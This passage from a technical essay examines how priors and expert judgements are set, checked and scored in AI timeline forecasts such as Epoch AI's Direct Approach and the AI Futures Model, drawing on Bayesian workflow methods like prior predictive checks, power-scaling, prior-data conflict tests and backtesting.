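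Epoch AI called this factor "perhaps the most subjective" in the model because it lacked reliable data on human judges. But an experiment could measure something close to it by timing people as they tried to detect the output of existing models. Even a rough result would probably have narrowed the forecast more than another poll.

### A prior that is surest about a one-parameter network

The model uses the Hoffmann formula, with normal priors for four of its parameters. A has a mean of 306 and B has a mean of 411, both with a standard deviation of 25. The exponents α and β have means of 0.34 and 0.28, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean for A is probably a typing error, since Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives 406.4, which is four standard deviations higher. Correcting it would have a modest effect. It would raise the model-size term A·N^(−α) by a third, the same change that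 lowering α by 0.011, about a fifth of its standard deviation, would make at 70 billion parameters.

Drawing A and α independently causes a much bigger problem:

| Exponent α | Term at 70 billion parameters | Term at 70 trillion | Term at 70 trillion if the value at 70 billion is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.219 | 0.0296 | 0.0085 |
| 0.34 | 0.063 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| 0.39 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 0.0042 |

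Moving α from one standard deviation below its mean to one above changes the term at 70 billion parameters by a factor of 12, even though Hoffmann and colleagues had trained a model of that size and measured its loss. At 70 trillion parameters, the factor is 24. If the prior had held the term fixed at 70 billion parameters, the factor at 70 trillion would be only two.

A is the value of the term for a network with a single parameter, so a standard deviation of 25 expresses near-certainty, to within about 8%, about a network that nobody would ever train. All the curves pivot around that point, which is almost 11 powers of ten below the models that people had measured. An analyst could fix this by replacing A with the size of the term at 70 billion parameters and giving that its own prior. This is the same remedy as describing an S-curve by its scores instead of its intercept.

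Epoch AI called its values "illustrative and highly speculative guesses". It had a reason to set wide priors, because Hoffmann and colleagues had used internet text and the forecast was about scientific writing. Some doubt about the loss at 70 billion parameters was therefore reasonable, but it was unreasonable to combine that doubt with near-certainty about the loss of a one-parameter network.

### Replacing three inputs with tournament forecasts

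In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast questions related to catastrophic risks. Some of the questions resembled inputs to the Direct Approach model. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the tournament's answers into the model in place of three of its defaults:

| | Model default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
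| Algorithmic progress (powers of ten per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Resulting median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Over ten years, spending rises 130-fold at the middle of the default range but only slightly more than doubles at the middle of the superforecasters' range.

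The comparison is rough, partly because the forecasters had finished by October 2022, before the research behind the defaults came out, and partly because the question about algorithms concerned training efficiency on ImageNet, an image-classification test. The intervals also differ. The defaults are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the forecasters' median 5th percentile to their median 95th. Entering a 90% interval into a model that takes 80% intervals makes the prior 28% too wide.

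The forecasters' own views also differed greatly from the model's output. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave transformative AI a 53% chance by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament the superforecasters themselves gave it 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth (world output at least 15% above its previous record), which may explain part of the gap. But the substitution also replaced only three of the model's inputs and kept its compute requirement, including the slowdown factor, which the forecasters were never asked about, so the output was not their own forecast.

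Epoch AI revised its defaults in October 2023, so the gap between 2036 and 2065 comes from a version it no longer uses. It raised algorithmic progress to 0.24–0.78 powers of ten a year. It also switched to the spending trend for all significant training runs, not just the largest, which raised yearly spending growth to 146–246%. The median date is now 2029.

The model also sets a judgment-based ceiling on the cost of a training run, as a share of world output with a median of about 0.14%, or roughly $165 billion. Faster growth made this ceiling more important, because spending now reaches it in about seven years instead of about 16.

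### Growth in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at a leading AI company and how fast AI will improve after that. It reports that data support only some of its parameter values and "the rest are intuitive guesses". The original version extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which coding would be fully automated, and that length is a judgement.

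METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for its complexity, counting 33 parameters, and for its sensitivity to one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Changing that parameter can move the forecast date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

For example, suppose the horizon is two hours and has to reach about 130 years of working time, which takes 17 doublings. The first doubling takes five months, and each later one takes g times as long as the one before.

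| g | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 years |
| 1.0 | 7.1 years |
| 1.1 | 16.9 years |

With g at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The actual model measures the gaps between horizon doublings in units of effective compute instead of months, but the effect is similar while effective compute grows steadily. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching from accelerating to plain exponential growth delayed full coding automation in his version of the model by five years, to 2034.

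The reanalysis of METR's data described earlier could not distinguish accelerating growth from exponential growth, so forecasters have to set g by judgement. AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and that the horizon must then become infinite. This is a good reason to expect growth to accelerate at some point, but it is weak evidence about whether g is below 1 today.

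### Imaginary laboratories

The model also has to say how coding labour and computing power combine to produce research. A reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement, gives a formula that amounts to

X = (a·C^(ζρ) + (1 − a)·L^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which a company completes experiments, C is its compute for experiments and L is its coding labour, all relative to today. The exponents ζ and λ create diminishing returns. A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other, and the parameter a sets their relative weight.

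Hardly anyone has an opinion about ρ. The forecasters therefore judged what would happen to human researchers in imaginary situations, such as having ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. Each answer gives an equation. With unlimited labour, L^(λρ) shrinks to zero, so

X = a^(1/ρ)

With ten times the compute and today's coders,

X = (a·10^(ζρ) + 1 − a)^(1/ρ)

Asking what would happen with unlimited compute gives (1 − a)^(1/ρ), and asking what would happen with ten times as many coders gives the information needed for λ. Four answers can therefore determine all four parameters.

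The forecasters' 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour ran from 2 to 201. If their distribution is lognormal, its median is about 20. That median and the model's default values for ρ (about −0.155) and ζ (0.65) give a = 0.63. Ten times the compute would then make research 2.5 times as fast, and unlimited compute about 600 times as fast. The last figure falls within the range of 100 to 1,000 times that METR's researcher independently suggested.

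This is a sound way to set parameters that nobody can judge directly, but nobody can score the answers, because no company will ever have unlimited coders. Other people's opinions are some help. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed their uncertainty. The top of their range is about the model's median, even though one would expect their figures to be higher than the model's because their question covered all intellectual work, not just coding.

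The model's forecasters also had a survey of 12 people on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model assumes that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. The survey answers roughly supported this assumption within the human range, but the model applies it to AI far beyond the best human researcher, where the survey provides no evidence.

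### Ceilings just above 100%

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 105%, a figure that METR calls somewhat arbitrary. The ceiling exceeds 100% because a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% never reaches it, which would mean that people always remained better at some coding tasks. A curve with ceiling c reaches 100% at ln(1/(c − 1)) on a log-odds scale with zero at the midpoint. That is 3.0 for a ceiling of 105% and 4.6 for 101%. Nobody could distinguish those ceilings with data on today's AI, but reaching 100% takes about 50% more progress beyond the midpoint if the ceiling is 101%.

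METR's own model has eight parameters and a ceiling of exactly 100%, so it forecasts when 99% of AI research will be automated, with a median of 2032. Its priors are triangular distributions based on "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". One of the most influential parameters is the speed of automation, defined by how much effective compute has to grow to raise the log-odds of automation by one unit. The assumed range is a factor of e^1.5 to e^4.2. Starting from 37.5% automation, the middle of the range assumed for January 2026, reaching 99% takes 5.1 such units. Effective compute would therefore have to grow about 2,000-fold at the low end of the range and 2 billion-fold at the high end. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take three years at the low end and more than eight at the high end. Having fewer parameters makes this sensitivity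 easier to see, but the remaining ones still need good priors.

Ceilings set by judgment can also contradict each other. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, once AI has automated AI research, software can still become 6 to 16 powers of ten more efficient before reaching its limits. Its log-uniform distributions are flat on a logarithmic scale and give no probability to values beyond their ends. The lognormal from the 2023 poll gives a 59% chance that the total possible gain from 2023 onward is below 6 powers of ten. A forecast that used only one of these priors would not show this disagreement.

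### Three numbers for coding uplift

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added another way to date full coding automation, partly because people disagreed so much about accelerating horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the uplift:

time = d · log₂((u_full − 1) / (u_now − 1))

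Here d is the doubling time of u − 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation, which puts full automation 21 months away. The next table changes one of these estimates at a time, using other figures he considered.

| Change | Months to full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
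| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 |
| Full automation needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The threshold matters much less than it did for time horizons, which is an improvement. The biggest uncertainty is now something companies could already measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between three sources. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because enthusiasts were less likely to take part. The other two are a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole and an internal Anthropic survey with an average of 4.

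The doubling time has a weaker basis. Anthropic's employee surveys suggest that uplift (u) rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 doubled about every two months. Adjusting for the latest AI model being unusually good for its date raises the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. However, the first survey figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change of measure. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If they exaggerate by a constant proportion, this affects the estimate of today's uplift more than the estimate of its growth rate, but nobody knows whether they do.

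The model gave similar dates for full automation whether it used uplift, time horizons or company revenue, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. This agreement is weak support, because the same person chose the parameters for all three methods and the rest of the model was the same. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but one of them had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his.

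The forecasters also adjust the model's output by judgement. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026, another forecaster lowered the model's 70% chance of full automation by January 2030 to 60%. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean the priors on the parameters don't fully represent the forecasters' beliefs.

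### The dispute over a judged saturation date

An earlier forecast by the same group, published in 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, relied partly on an estimate of when AI would reach the highest achievable score on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-curve to past scores, using a ceiling they chose themselves, but they set the saturation date by judgment instead of taking it from the curve. A critic objected to both choices.

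Two of the forecasters replied that forecasters should be free to adjust a fit using their judgement. They saw no point in a curve that levelled off at 0.5, because the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0 and better solutions probably exist. They accepted that their ceiling was a guess and that they should have told readers more clearly about the adjusted dates.

The reply is convincing about the ceiling, since early scores seldom determine one and the reference solutions are good evidence that 0.5 is too low. It is less convincing about the date. Suppose the best score is 0.6, the ceiling is 1.5 and the fitted slope is 1.0 logit a year. The curve then reaches 95% of its ceiling in 3.3 years. A forecaster who expects this in two years is implicitly claiming either that the slope is 1.7 or that progress won't follow an S-curve. She may be right, but if she changes only the date, readers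 can't tell which claim she is making. She could make it explicit by treating the date as an elicited answer and solving for the slope.

### An index that ranks people in advance

A 2026 Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index replaces each AI model's single capability number with scores on four skills, including abstract reasoning and agentic work. It also treats groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers.

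Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of skills. Its developers therefore added two priors. The first is a strict ordering in which, for example, experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. The second makes it likely, but not certain, that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps between releases.

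With both priors, all ten runs found the same four skills, and the predictions of held-out scores improved. But four runs placed the human groups differently from the other six while fitting the data equally well. In the six, the best AI models had reached the level of skilled generalists on agentic work by late August 2026 and would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. In the four, the models would soon be ahead of every human group on agentic work, but they ranked lower on abstract reasoning than in the six and were still below the average adult.

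The developers based their headline dates on the six runs. However, six runs out of ten does not imply a 60% probability, because a run's solution can depend on where it starts. The ordering is mostly common sense, although it is not obvious that experts are at least as good as generalists at abstract puzzles, which may be unrelated to their field. The index also has no ceilings for individual benchmarks, which the developers suggest adding in future. Without them, if faulty tasks keep every score on a benchmark below 60%, the index will rate that benchmark as extremely difficult.

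### Which of these numbers are elicited

Few of the numbers in these forecasts come from elicitation in the strict sense, in which an analyst asks people about defined quantities and converts their answers by a stated method.

| Number | Where it came from | Elicited in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament inputs for spending and algorithms | Forecasters' quantiles for observable quantities | Yes, but for another purpose |
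| Slowdown factor and limit on algorithmic progress | Internal polls, summarised as lognormals | Partly, since the separate answers are unpublished |
| Exponents in the Direct Approach model | Published estimates, with spreads chosen by the forecasters | No |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | The forecasters' answers to their own questions | No, though the questions are suitable |
| Coding uplift today | Surveys and a study, weighed by the forecasters | Partly |
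| Order of the human groups | The developers' assumption | No |

A forecaster's own guess can be a reasonable prior, especially when few people know the subject better. But if she also builds the model, she can see how each guess moves the final date, and even an honest forecaster may settle on the values that give the date she expected. Asking two or three outsiders the same questions about imaginary laboratories before anyone runs the model would take little effort and show how much the forecast depends on who answered.

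## Checking the prior and revising it

A prior can match every answer an expert gave and still imply results she would call absurd, because a few answers describe only a small part of the curve. The analyst can check for such results before any new scores arrive. Once the scores arrive, he can also test how much the forecast depends on the prior and whether the prior was a good one.

### Simulating curves before the data

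In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws a few hundred sets of parameters from the prior, calculates a curve for each, adds the scatter of individual models and plots the results. The check uses no real scores, so the analyst can change the prior and repeat the check without using the data several times, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out.

The analyst needs to know in advance which simulated results would be absurd. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) compares the simulated data with extreme values chosen from knowledge of the subject. For Ledger-400, the analyst might rule out curves that fall as compute grows and curves that need more than ten orders of magnitude of compute to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. That climb takes 4.4/k orders of magnitude, where k is the slope.

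The analyst who earlier mistook a forecast of one model's score for a forecast of the average score got a slope prior centered at 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.66. In a simulation from that prior, about 3% of the curves fall and another 8% climb too slowly. With a midpoint at 10^25.7 and a ceiling of 90%, the slowest acceptable curve predicts a score of about 15% for models with only 10^22 operations, which a bookkeeping expert would probably find ridiculous. With the correct standard deviation of 0.35, only about 1% of the curves fall or climb too slowly.

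Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, show how badly vague priors can fail this check. They wanted to predict ground-level air pollution from satellite estimates. Vague priors of a kind that statisticians sometimes recommend produced impossible pollution levels. They then centred the priors on the assumption that the satellite estimates were roughly right. Some simulated concentrations still exceeded 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, which is very high, but they accepted this because they think a prior should give some probability to extreme but plausible datasets and none to completely implausible ones. By this standard, an analyst who narrows a prior until every simulated curve looks likely has narrowed it too much.

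Gabry and colleagues also recommend viewing whole simulated datasets one at a time, like a flip book, because separate plots of each parameter can't show how the parameters work together. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) similarly simulates 1,000 epidemics and plots the underlying curves, then the range in the number of students ill in bed each day once random variation is included. A plot of simulated losses would also have exposed the problem with Epoch AI's independent priors for A and α.

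The expert should see some of these simulations too, especially consequences she wasn't asked about, because her agreement with a number she has already given mostly shows that the fitting worked. For example, the Ledger-400 expert gave scores at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^28 operations. A curve with a slope of 1.25 and a ceiling of 90% needs about 2,100 times as much compute to rise from 10% to 80%. If she expects effective compute to grow tenfold a year, that rise takes 3.3 years. If she thinks it will take two, either the slope or her compute forecast has to change.

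### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Once scores are in, the analyst can test how much the posterior depends on the prior by changing the prior's strength. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior density to a power α and leave the likelihood alone:

posterior ∝ p(θ)^α · p(y | θ)

An α of 2 doubles the weight of the prior, and an α of ½ halves it. For a normal prior, weighting by α divides the standard deviation by √α. The analyst then does the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like doubling or halving the number of observations.

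The forecaster who considered ceilings of 60%, 80% and 100%, and then saw a score of 70%, provides a small example:

| Change | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 80% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Prior doubled in strength | 0.8% | 65.1% | 34.1% |
| Prior halved in strength | 2.1% | 46.0% | 51.9% |
| Likelihood doubled in strength | 0.1% | 44.0% | 55.9% |
| Likelihood halved in strength | 5.9% | 54.6% | 39.5% |

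Halving the prior's strength is enough to change which ceiling is most probable, so she should not report 80% as a finding.

With a realistic model, the analyst can avoid refitting by reweighting each existing posterior draw by p(θ)^(α−1). This works as long as α stays close to 1, and priorsense, an R package by Kallioinen and colleagues, warns when the weights become unreliable. The package also measures how far each posterior distribution moves per doubling of α and flags values of 0.05 or more. For a normal distribution, a value of 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations.

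| Scaling the prior | Scaling the likelihood | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Clear effect | The data dominate |
| Clear effect | Clear effect | The prior and the data conflict |
| Clear effect | Little effect | The data contain little information about this quantity |

A ceiling usually belongs in the last row. Suppose the early scores don't determine the ceiling, as with the three curves that met at 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and the expert's prior for it has a standard deviation of 6 points. The prior then adds about 1 point of uncertainty to the predicted score at 10^25 operations and 5.3 points at 10^27. Halving the prior's strength raises these figures to 1.4 and 7.5. The forecast for the next model hardly changes, but the forecast for a model with a hundred times the compute becomes noticeably wider. Kallioinen and colleagues likewise suggest looking at predictions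 when a model's individual parameters are hard to interpret.

Their example of a conflict is a regression that predicts body fat from 13 measurements. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Simulations from the prior looked reasonable, and so did the fitted estimates. But the coefficient for wrist size was sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, with sensitivity values of 0.12 and 0.09 respectively. Wrist size varies much less than waist size, so a realistic coefficient for it had to be larger in magnitude than the prior made likely. With priors adjusted to each measurement's spread, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared.

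Kallioinen and colleagues changed that prior because it was unintentionally informative. They warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop, and say that a prior based on real knowledge may need to stay unchanged. The method will also never warn about a flat prior from 0 to 100% on a ceiling, however much that prior affects the forecast, because raising a flat distribution to any power leaves it flat.

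### When a result contradicts the prior

Suppose an expert gives a median of 0.70 for the next model's score, with a 90% interval of 0.55 to 0.82, and the model scores 0.90. On the log-odds scale, the median is 0.85 and the interval runs from 0.20 to 1.52. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 0.40. The result has log-odds of 2.20, which puts it (2.20 − 0.85)/0.40 = 3.4 standard deviations above the median. If her distribution was right, a result at least that far from the median, in either direction, had a probability of about one in 1,400.

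*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) defines such a conflict as a prior that puts most of its probability on parameter values that make the observed data surprising. It measures the surprise as the probability, under the prior predictive distribution, of a result no more likely than the one observed. This distribution includes the noise in the result as well as the uncertainty in the prior. If the expert had been forecasting the average of many models, and single models vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.37 logits, the relevant standard deviation would be √(0.40² + 0.37²) = 0.54. The same score would then be 2.5 standard deviations out, and the probability of a result no more likely than that would be about 1 in 75.

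In that second case, Bayes' rule gives a compromise. The posterior for the average score has a median of 83% and a 90% interval of 76% to 88%. Its standard deviation in log-odds is 0.27, down from 0.40, and would have been the same if the model had scored 70% as expected. With normal distributions, the posterior standard deviation doesn't depend on whether the data match the expert's prior, so the analyst can't use it to detect a conflict. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student's t distribution, would let the estimate move closer to the data when the prior and the data are far apart.

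More data can make a conflict harmless. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, the prior is centred on a success rate of 20%, but nine of ten trials succeed, which has a surprise probability of 0.00012. The most probable rate afterwards is 39%, which neither the prior nor the data support. If 900 of 1,000 trials had succeeded, it would be 88%, and for many purposes the prior would no longer matter. For a ceiling, however, enough data may take years to arrive. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the posterior with one from an uninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. They find it hard to justify changing a prior simply to remove a conflict.

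A lack of conflict between the prior and the data does not necessarily mean that the expert judged well. With a flat prior on the success rate, every number of successes is equally likely in advance, so no result can be surprising.

### Why the score was 90%

The analyst should first check that the test met the conditions in the question, including the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts. If it did, there are several other explanations:

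| Explanation | Evidence for it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The expert was overconfident | Her other intervals also miss too often, in both directions | Widen her intervals |
| The training recipe changed | Other models with the new recipe beat the curve by a similar amount, and models without it don't | Add a recipe term or move the midpoint |
| The test leaked | The model does much worse on new tasks of the same kind | Leave the score out |
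| The curve is wrong | Models from many developers miss the curve in the same direction over the same range of compute | Use a different formula |

A leak is probably the easiest of these to test for. Suppose an accountant writes 100 new tasks for Ledger-400, and the model scores 72% on them, compared with 90% on the original tasks. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new tasks might be harder, so the analyst should also test a model that is older than the benchmark, which cannot have seen the original tasks. The analyst can also check tasks whose listed answers are wrong. If the model gives the listed answer to 15 of 20 such tasks, it has probably memorised the answer key.

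Overconfidence is much harder to establish from one result. With ten results, the analyst can compare a prior whose centre is free to move with one whose spread is free to grow. The expert was biased if only moving the centre improves the fit, and overconfident if only widening the spread does. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2021), in *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking*, embed the prior in a larger family in this way and note that different expansions can reveal the kind of conflict.

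Evans and Moshonov advise checking the formula before the prior, because judging a prior over the parameters of a wrong curve is pointless. An S-curve can pass through almost any single score, so this check also needs several results. The analyst can fit the curve, simulate new datasets from the posterior and compare them with the real one. Gabry and colleagues caution that this uses the same data to fit the curve and to check it, and that a feature the fit directly controls will nearly always match. The average gap between scores and curve is such a feature, so the gap for the five newest models is a better choice.

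A few months of high scores are also weak evidence for a higher slope. Ho and colleagues tried to detect accelerations in simulated benchmark data. They could detect a doubling in the pace of progress for all models within two or three months under moderate noise. However, they also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

### Comparing experts once the data are in

If several experts gave distributions for the same quantity, the analyst can rank them by how well each one anticipated the data. The data agreement criterion, which Bousquet proposed in 2008, does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between distributions used earlier for fitting priors:

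DAC = KL(data posterior, expert's prior) / KL(data posterior, benchmark prior)

The data posterior is what someone with almost no prior opinion would believe after seeing the data, and the benchmark prior is that person's very wide starting point. A DAC above 1 means that the expert's prior was further from the data posterior than the benchmark prior was. If the data posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an expert's prior of 0.5 ± 1 has a divergence of 0.125 from it. A benchmark prior of 0 ± 30 has a divergence of 2.902, so the expert's DAC is 0.125/2.902, or about 0.04.

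In *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2018) extended the criterion to several experts and tried it on four directors of a financial institution. Each director had forecast the average turnover of the institution's 104 professionals in the first quarter of 2016. The values below are on a disguised scale and include those from the later *Correction* to the paper.

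| Director | Forecast | Standard deviation | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Directors 1 and 2 gave almost the same forecast, but director 2 was more certain and scored twice as badly on the DAC. A Bayes factor, which compares how probable each prior made the data, slightly favours director 2, by 1.22 to 1. Veen and colleagues prefer the DAC here because it penalises overconfidence more.

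The cut-off of 1 is less useful than the ranking because it depends on the benchmark prior. The table uses a flat benchmark from 0 to 5. With a much wider normal benchmark, all four directors fall below 1, although their order stays the same. An analyst could make almost any expert pass by choosing a vague enough benchmark. The ranking is also based on one quarter's turnover, so director 4 may just have been lucky.

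The expert who said 0.70 would have a DAC of about 2.8 if we treat her forecast as one for the average, use the scatter of 0.37 logits, and choose a benchmark prior that is nearly flat on the score. If she had given the same median but an interval twice as wide in log-odds, her DAC would have been about 0.9.

### Backtesting and scoring

In a backtest, the analyst hides the scores of models released after a cut-off date, fits the curve to the older models and forecasts the hidden scores. The analyst then moves the cut-off forward and repeats this. Each forecast must use only information from before its cut-off, including for any priors borrowed from other benchmarks.

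To score the forecasts, he needs a rule that considers the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, y is the actual result, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 60% and 80%, and the result is 80%. On average, a draw is 10 points from the result and two draws are 10 points apart, so the CRPS is 10 − ½ × 10 = 5. A forecast of exactly 70% would score 10, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

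A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The next table shows three normal forecasts, each with a mean of 70%.

| Stated standard deviation | CRPS if the result is 78% | Average CRPS if the true standard deviation is 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 8 points | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 16 points | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The forecaster who states the correct uncertainty does best on average. All three would be equally good if we judged them only by the error of their means.

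Before making their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues ran the most systematic of the published backtests described here. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for leading models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

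| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through chatbot ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a summary of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used chatbot ratings for their published forecasts because nearly every leading model has one. Errors of 8 to 10 points are respectable, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers say they have little evidence about longer ones. The error measure doesn't account for stated uncertainty, so the backtest can't show whether intervals were too narrow. The backtest also didn't check beliefs about ceilings, because all six curves had a fixed ceiling of 100%.

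Ho and colleagues looked further ahead, but from only one date. They extended the trend in their capability scores from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that later set a new record was a reasoning model, starting with OpenAI's o1. They deliberately chose the hardest moment, just before those models appeared, so the result is reassuring about their method. But estimating a typical error would require many cut-off dates, and one year is still a short period for testing a prior on a ceiling.

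A backtest can assess a curve, a fitting method or a prior taken from older benchmarks, but not a human expert, because she remembers how the held-out models performed. Her forecasts can only be scored as new results come in.

### Counting the same scores twice

Her memory also causes a problem for the fit, because a prior shouldn't include the data that will update it. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) says that simulating from the prior isn't cheating as long as the analyst doesn't set the prior from the data he is about to analyse.

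Counting the same data twice makes an estimate look too precise, as with the language model that had learned a benchmark's published scores, and each repetition makes the error worse. If the analyst adjusted the prior to match each fit and then fitted the same scores again, ten rounds would cut the standard deviation to less than a third of its correct value.

With experts, the double counting is usually partial and harder to see. Suppose an expert's private knowledge alone would give a standard deviation of 0.42, and the published scores alone would give the same. She combines them correctly and states 0.30. If the analyst then adds the published scores to the fit, he gets 0.24, so the interval is a fifth too narrow. Asking her to forget the scores is unlikely to work, and she may not know how much they influenced her.

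On the day of the interview, the analyst records the benchmark version, the exact questions, the expert's quantiles before and after any discussion, and her reasons. He also lists the scores she has seen, including any unpublished ones she may know from working for a developer. He then treats her distribution as her belief on that date and fits the curve only to scores she had not seen. Publishing a time-stamped copy of the record lets others confirm that the forecast came before those scores.

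This can leave him with very few scores to fit. If he needs the old ones to estimate the slope, he can ask the expert only about the ceiling. Early scores have little bearing on the ceiling, so little evidence gets counted twice. Or he can use power-scaling to give the old scores a weight of 0, ½ and 1 in turn. If the forecast for 2030 is about the same each time, the double counting doesn't matter much.

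The same record makes honest revision possible. After the score of 0.90, the expert may well want to revise her distribution for the next model. The analyst dates the new distribution and leaves the 0.90 out of any fit that uses it, because the expert has already taken that score into account. The analyst also keeps the old distribution and scores both against later models to see whether the revision was an improvement.
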